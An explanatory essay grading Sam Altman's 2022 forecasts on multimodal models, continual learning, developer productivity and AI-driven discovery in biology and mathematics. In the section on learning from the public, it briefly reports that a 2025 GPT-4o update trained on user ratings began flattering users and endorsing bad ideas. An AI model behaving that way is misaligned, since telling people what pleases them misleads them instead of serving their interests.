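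The forecast of one model for every kind of data was partly met by the end of 2025. Single models could handle text, images and sound, and could process video but not generate it. The forecast was moderately difficult. The idea was familiar, because in May 2022 DeepMind had published Gato, a single network that could chat, describe pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. But Gato was mediocre at most of these tasks, and nobody knew whether one network could do them all well.

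### Whether the models see reliably

Companies usually use MMMU, which Xiang Yue and colleagues introduced in November 2023, to measure how well a model understands pictures. It has 11,500 questions from university exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. A model might have to read a circuit diagram, a medical scan or sheet music. The benchmark's "human experts" were 90 final-year students, who answered questions in their own subjects and could use textbooks but not the internet. The weakest group scored 76.2 per cent, the middle one 82.6 and the best 88.6.

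GPT-4 with image input scored 56 per cent in the original paper. GPT-4o scored 69.1 per cent in May 2024, and GPT-5.1 scored 85.4 per cent in November 2025, between the scores of the middle and the best students.

A model can answer some of these questions correctly without the picture, because the wording and answer choices contain enough clues. MMMU-Pro, a version the same researchers released in September 2024, removes such questions, offers up to ten choices instead of four, and puts some questions inside the image. GPT-4o's score fell to 51.9 per cent on this version. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 81 per cent on it in November 2025, so most of the progress since then did not come from answering without the picture.

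Models did less well on simple visual tasks. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues gave four leading models seven tasks that a young child could do, such as saying whether two circles overlap, counting how often two lines cross, or naming a circled letter. The models averaged about 58 per cent, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78 per cent. When the researchers examined open models, they found that the part that processes the picture usually had the information needed, but the language model failed to use it.

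In 2025, some of the same researchers tested newer models with altered pictures of familiar things, such as an animal with an extra leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models counted correctly only 17 per cent of the time. They mostly gave the usual number, apparently relying on what they had learned about animals and logos instead of on the picture.

Jonathan Roberts and colleagues published ZeroBench, a set of 100 difficult visual puzzles, in February 2025. All 20 models they tested scored zero, but they had removed questions that the models of the day could answer, so later scores are more informative. The best models of late 2025 solved roughly one in ten puzzles, a far slower improvement than on MMMU.

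Multimodal models were still not reliable at the end of 2025, so Altman's forecast would have failed if he had promised reliability. Models with high exam scores can still make mistakes that no person would make, and users can't easily tell which pictures will cause them. Voice models had similar gaps in 2026. After a man posted a video of himself asking ChatGPT's voice model to time his run, which it could not do, Altman said a working timer was about a year away, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year*.

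### Models that keep learning

Altman also forecast models that "continuously learn". Search Engine Journal quoted him saying that GPT models' knowledge stopped when their training ended and that the models did not improve with use. He expected both shortcomings to be fixed.

A model learns by adjusting its parameters, or weights. In training, software measures the model's error L on some examples and calculates how L would change if each weight w changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error: w ← w − η∇L, where ∇L is the slope of the error and η sets the size of the step. After training ends, all users' conversations run on the same weights and don't change them. GPT-4o's first version, for example, came out in May 2024 with training data that ended in October 2023.

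Companies could in principle keep training a model, but new training tends to damage what the model learned before, because the same weights store many different things. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta measured it by teaching a model new facts and then testing it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent when they updated all the weights, and by 71 per cent with a common method that uses less computing power by training a small add-on. The score fell by 11 per cent when they updated only a few memory slots specific to the new facts.

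Learning from the public carries another risk. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter people and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A model that changed itself after every conversation could go wrong in the same way before anyone had tested the new version.

Companies have instead given models better access to information. With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents or the web and pastes the most relevant passages into the model's input. ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI began testing in February 2024 and extended to all of a user's past chats in April 2025, works on the same principle. If a user mentions a nut allergy in March, the software can add a note about it to a request for recipes in June. The model processes the note like any other text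 and no longer has it once the user deletes it.

These features address both of Altman's complaints. Web search makes the training date matter less, and with memory, ChatGPT becomes more useful to a person who uses it often. Brockman told Kantrowitz that without memory it was "almost like talking to a stranger". A model can even pick up a new pattern from examples in its input. But unlike a person who has practised a skill, it has to reread those examples each time it uses the pattern, and there is a limit to how much it can read at once.

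The strongest evidence for the forecast comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. In September 2025 it described how it retrains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using data on which suggestions people accept, and releases new versions several times a day. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 per cent more often. The model learns from use, but it does one narrow job and gets an immediate, clear signal each time somebody accepts or ignores a suggestion, while a general chatbot seldom gets a signal showing whether its advice was good.

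Altman was talking about general models such as GPT, and none of the leading ones learned continuously from use by the end of 2025, so this forecast was not met. It was also one of his hardest to meet, because it needed a research advance that OpenAI did not have. He seems to have changed his aim as well. In May 2025 he told a Sequoia Capital audience that his ideal was a tiny reasoning model that never retrains and has a user's whole life in its context (the text and other data it can read at once). He imagined a context of a trillion tokens, or pieces of text, about a million times what most leading models could then take.

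OpenAI was still working around the limit in August 2026. Uberti and Malkani explain that when a spoken conversation with GPT-Live grows too long for the model to hold, the system loads a shortened version into a second copy of the model and switches to that copy while the first keeps talking. The user hears no break, but the second copy has the same weights as the first.

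## New scientific knowledge from AI

Altman told Hoffman that people were making a "systemic mistake" about AI. They now accepted that language models would handle text, images and even video, but they still thought AI would only repeat what people had already done and would never cure cancer. He expected experts to be more surprised by this mistake than by any other. He then named three ways AI could speed up science: specialised products such as AlphaFold, tools that make every researcher more productive, and "a bigger third one later".

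### AlphaFold and an AI-designed drug

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, and in July 2022, a few weeks before the Greylock summit, DeepMind published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Altman was therefore pointing to a success that biologists already knew about, and he forecast that people would see "way more" of the same.

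AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, also predicts how proteins attach to DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) describe in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* how it starts with randomly placed atoms and moves them step by step into a plausible arrangement. This method tends to invent tidy shapes for parts of proteins that have none, so they also trained the model on predictions from an older AlphaFold, which shows those parts as long, loose loops. On 428 pairs of a protein and a small molecule, AlphaFold 3 was far more accurate than Vina, a standard program for the task, even though only Vina was given the protein's measured structure. AlphaFold 3 was weaker on RNA, where it was less accurate than the best entry in a 2022 competition, which human experts had helped produce.

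In October 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. David Baker of the University of Washington won the other half for designing new proteins by computer.

Altman's forecast about specialised tools came true, but it was easy to make. AlphaFold is not a language model, so its success does not show that he was right about language models. It learned from protein structures that biologists had already measured, and it only predicts structures.

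Drugs are a harder test, because they have to work in patients. The best-known AI-designed candidate is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients survive three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose doctors led the drug's trial. Insilico's software picked out the enzyme TNIK as a target, then generated molecules that might block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a molecule.

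*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase 2a trial in 71 patients. For 12 weeks, 17 patients took a placebo and three groups of 18 took different doses of the drug, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which. The trial mainly tested safety. Across the three drug groups, 72 to 83 per cent of patients had an adverse event, compared with 71 per cent on the placebo. The adverse events that most often made patients stop treatment were liver toxicity and diarrhoea.

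The encouraging result came from a secondary measure, the amount of air a patient can force out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 ml in patients who took the highest daily dose all at once (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 186) and fell by an average of 20 ml in those on the placebo (95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 116 to a rise of 76). The difference is about 119 ml, but a rough calculation from the two intervals gives it a range that just includes zero. The comparison also covers only 35 people and uses the most successful of three treatments. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes that another small trial will test the drug in 60 patients in the United States.

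This is a very long way from curing cancer. Rentosertib is for a different disease, and nobody has shown that it cures that one. *AI Meets IPF*, written by the drug's developers when the trial results came out, says that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet made it through clinical testing.

### Whether researchers became twice as productive

Altman said that tools such as Copilot would let engineers and scientists be "twice as productive", and that this was already happening. He may have been thinking of a test of Copilot on 95 freelance programmers, which GitHub, owned by Microsoft, had finished two months before the interview. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The researchers asked each programmer to write a simple web server in JavaScript and paid more for finishing sooner. Among those who finished, those with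 Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, so Copilot users were 2.3 times as fast.

However, a toy web server is about the best case for a language model, because the task is short, needs no knowledge of an existing project, and resembles many examples on the web. The experiment measured the quality of the code only with 12 automatic tests. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, every later study of a broader group found a smaller gain. In one of these, a trial described in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and estimated that AI reduced the time it took by about 21 per cent, with a wide margin of error.

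Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and even afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence, because even experienced people can be wrong about whether it saves them any.

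METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, and this time the estimates pointed to a gain:

| Period | Participants | Work | Change in time with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2022 | 95 freelancers | One small program | 56% less (21% to 89% less) |
| Summer 2024 | 96 Google engineers | One complex task | About 21% less (wide interval) |
| February–June 2025 | 16 experienced programmers | 246 of their own tasks | 19% more (2% to 39% more) |
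| From August 2025 | 10 of those 16 | Their own tasks | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) |
| From August 2025 | 47 newly recruited programmers | Their own tasks | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |

METR (2026) considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to risk doing by hand. One reported avoiding any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. Even so, neither of the later intervals includes a 50 per cent cut in time, which is what doubling a programmer's speed would require.

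Scientists also do much besides writing code. Suppose a biologist spends a fifth of her time programming and AI halves that time. She could then do the same work in 90 per cent of the time, which would raise her output by about 11 per cent. If AI did all her programming instantly, her output would rise by only 25 per cent, because her experiments would take as long as before.

Scientists who use AI publish more. In *Science* in December 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues examined about two million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. After authors began to show signs of using language models, their output rose by about a third on arXiv, used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, and by more than half on sites for biology and social science. The researchers could not assign AI at random, so some authors' output may already have been rising.

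More papers do not necessarily mean more knowledge. A language model can help a scientist split one result into two papers, or write up a weak result that she would once have abandoned. Kusumegi and colleagues found that polished, complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but that among papers written with AI it was associated with a lower chance of journal publication. Editors and reviewers therefore have more to read and are less able to judge papers by their writing. Qianyue Hao and colleagues studied 41 million papers and reported in *Nature* in January 2026 that scientists who used AI of any kind published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics under study shrank by nearly 5 per cent.

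In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote in a widely reported study that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44 per cent more materials. Six months later MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data.

Altman's forecast about productivity had partly come true by the end of 2025. Researchers widely used AI tools, which probably saved time, but nobody had shown that a typical engineer or scientist had become twice as productive. After Copilot, the size of the gain was much harder to foresee than the fact that there would be one.

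### An AI scientist

The "bigger third one" was the self-improving AI scientist. Only paraphrases of Altman's description are available, because the published transcript ends before he gives it. According to the summary of Greylock's video, he thought such a system could also help with alignment, the problem of making AI act in humanity's interest.

The first good evidence that a language model could discover something came from Google DeepMind in December 2023. Its system, FunSearch, worked on the cap set problem, which resembles the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, with three options for each. Three cards make a "set" if, on every feature, they are all the same or all different. A player can lay out at most 20 cards without a set among them. Mathematicians want to know how large such a collection can be when the cards have more features,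 and nobody knows the exact answer for more than six features.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, explain how FunSearch looks for large collections:

1. A language model writes a short program that gives every card a priority.
2. Fixed code goes through the cards in that order and keeps each one that does not complete a set.
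3. An automatic checker counts the cards kept and throws out programs that crash or break the rules.
4. The system shows two of the better programs to the model and asks for an improved version.

After about a million attempts, FunSearch found a collection of 512 cards with eight features, up from the previous record of 496. The language model often wrote nonsense, but the checker discarded it. The collection was larger than any known before, so the model could not have copied it from its training data. The researchers could also read the winning program. In a related problem, they noticed a symmetry in one of FunSearch's programs and used it to find even better results.

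AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works the same way on a larger scale. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that FunSearch changed at most 20 lines of a program, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds. It also needs thousands of attempts instead of millions, because it uses stronger models and gives them more information about what has already worked. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer about three-quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time.

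AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the standard method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48.

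Saving one multiplication matters because a computer can split huge matrices into smaller and smaller blocks and use the method at each level. The work of multiplying two n×n matrices then grows as n raised to the power log₄ 48, or about 2.792, instead of log₄ 49, or about 2.807. Older methods used only 46 multiplications, but they relied on ab equaling ba, which is not generally true when a and b are blocks.

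AlphaEvolve's method needed complex numbers, which include the square root of minus one. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, 2025) presented a version that needs only ordinary fractions.

AlphaEvolve improved itself slightly. It sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, the model that writes AlphaEvolve's programs, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). But people still chose the problems and wrote the code that checked the solutions, often difficult work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts spending many months working out which hidden constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

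### Finding an answer and discovering one

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that this was badly misleading. He marked a problem "open" on the site if he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Weil deleted his post.

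GPT-5 had still done something useful, because a solution in an obscure paper, perhaps under a different name, does little good if nobody working on the problem knows about it. But Altman had forecast new knowledge, and GPT-5 had retrieved knowledge that people already had. A claim of discovery therefore needs a literature search as well as a correct proof. It was easier to show that results from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve were new, because those systems were used to try to beat published records.

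GPT-5 contributed to some discoveries. In November 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI and colleagues from several universities published a collection of cases that included four new mathematical results. Altman described the progress modestly in an interview that autumn with a16z, a venture capital firm, mentioning scientists who had posted online about a "novel math discovery" or a small advance in physics or biology, as quoted by StationLM.

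Altman's forecast that AI would add to scientific knowledge came true within 16 months, with FunSearch. It was one of his hardest forecasts to make, because OpenAI had no model in August 2022 whose results could have confirmed it. He also forecast an AI scientist that could choose its own questions, test its ideas and substantially improve itself, but nobody had built one by the end of 2025.

### The results of 2026

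AI settled several of the most famous problems in mathematics in 2026. In November, a proof made with AI established the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the values at which a certain function equals zero, and it implies that a known formula gives the number of primes below any large number x with an error not much larger than √x.

That month OpenAI also published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. An exponent of 9/4 means that multiplying two large n×n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps, so doubling n increases the work about 4.8 times, compared with 6.9 times for AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method.

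OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. The November paper adds a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. AlphaEvolve could not have shown this by running programs and scoring them, because failing to find a better program does not prove that none exists. OpenAI checked the exponent with Lean, software that verifies each logical step of a proof.

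On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The conjecture held that if a four-dimensional space can be stretched continuously into a sphere, it can also be matched to one smoothly, without creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that cannot be matched smoothly to the ordinary one, and Lean verified the main result. Grigori Perelman's 2002–2003 proof was of the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

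AI also took on more of the work of building AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The October figure ranged from 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users to 79 per cent for monitoring training runs. By this measure, an AI scientist that helps to improve itself was closer than in March, but people still chose the tasks, and the agents did not complete more than half of them without help.

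OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI safety, gives 2031 as his median date for the automation of AI research, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast.

### Why mathematics moved before laboratory science

A computer can check a mathematical answer quickly. FunSearch could try a million programs because testing each one took minutes at most, and Lean can check a proof without a physical experiment. Developers can also use such checks to reward a model for correct answers during training. By contrast, testing one drug on 71 people took years of preparation and 12 weeks of treatment, and still left doubt about whether it worked. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve cannot take on problems that require experiments by hand.

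AlphaFold is only a partial exception. Biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures and storing them in a public database, so DeepMind could compare its predictions with known structures. No comparable database records how patients would respond to untested molecules.

Altman partly anticipated this difficulty. According to the summary of Greylock's video, he said in 2022 that AI could supply good ideas for the life sciences but that somebody would still have to test them. He advised start-ups to make their experiments quick and cheap, and hoped for much better simulators. An accurate simulator of the human body would let an AI system test drugs the way AlphaEvolve tests programs, but building one would require many experiments.
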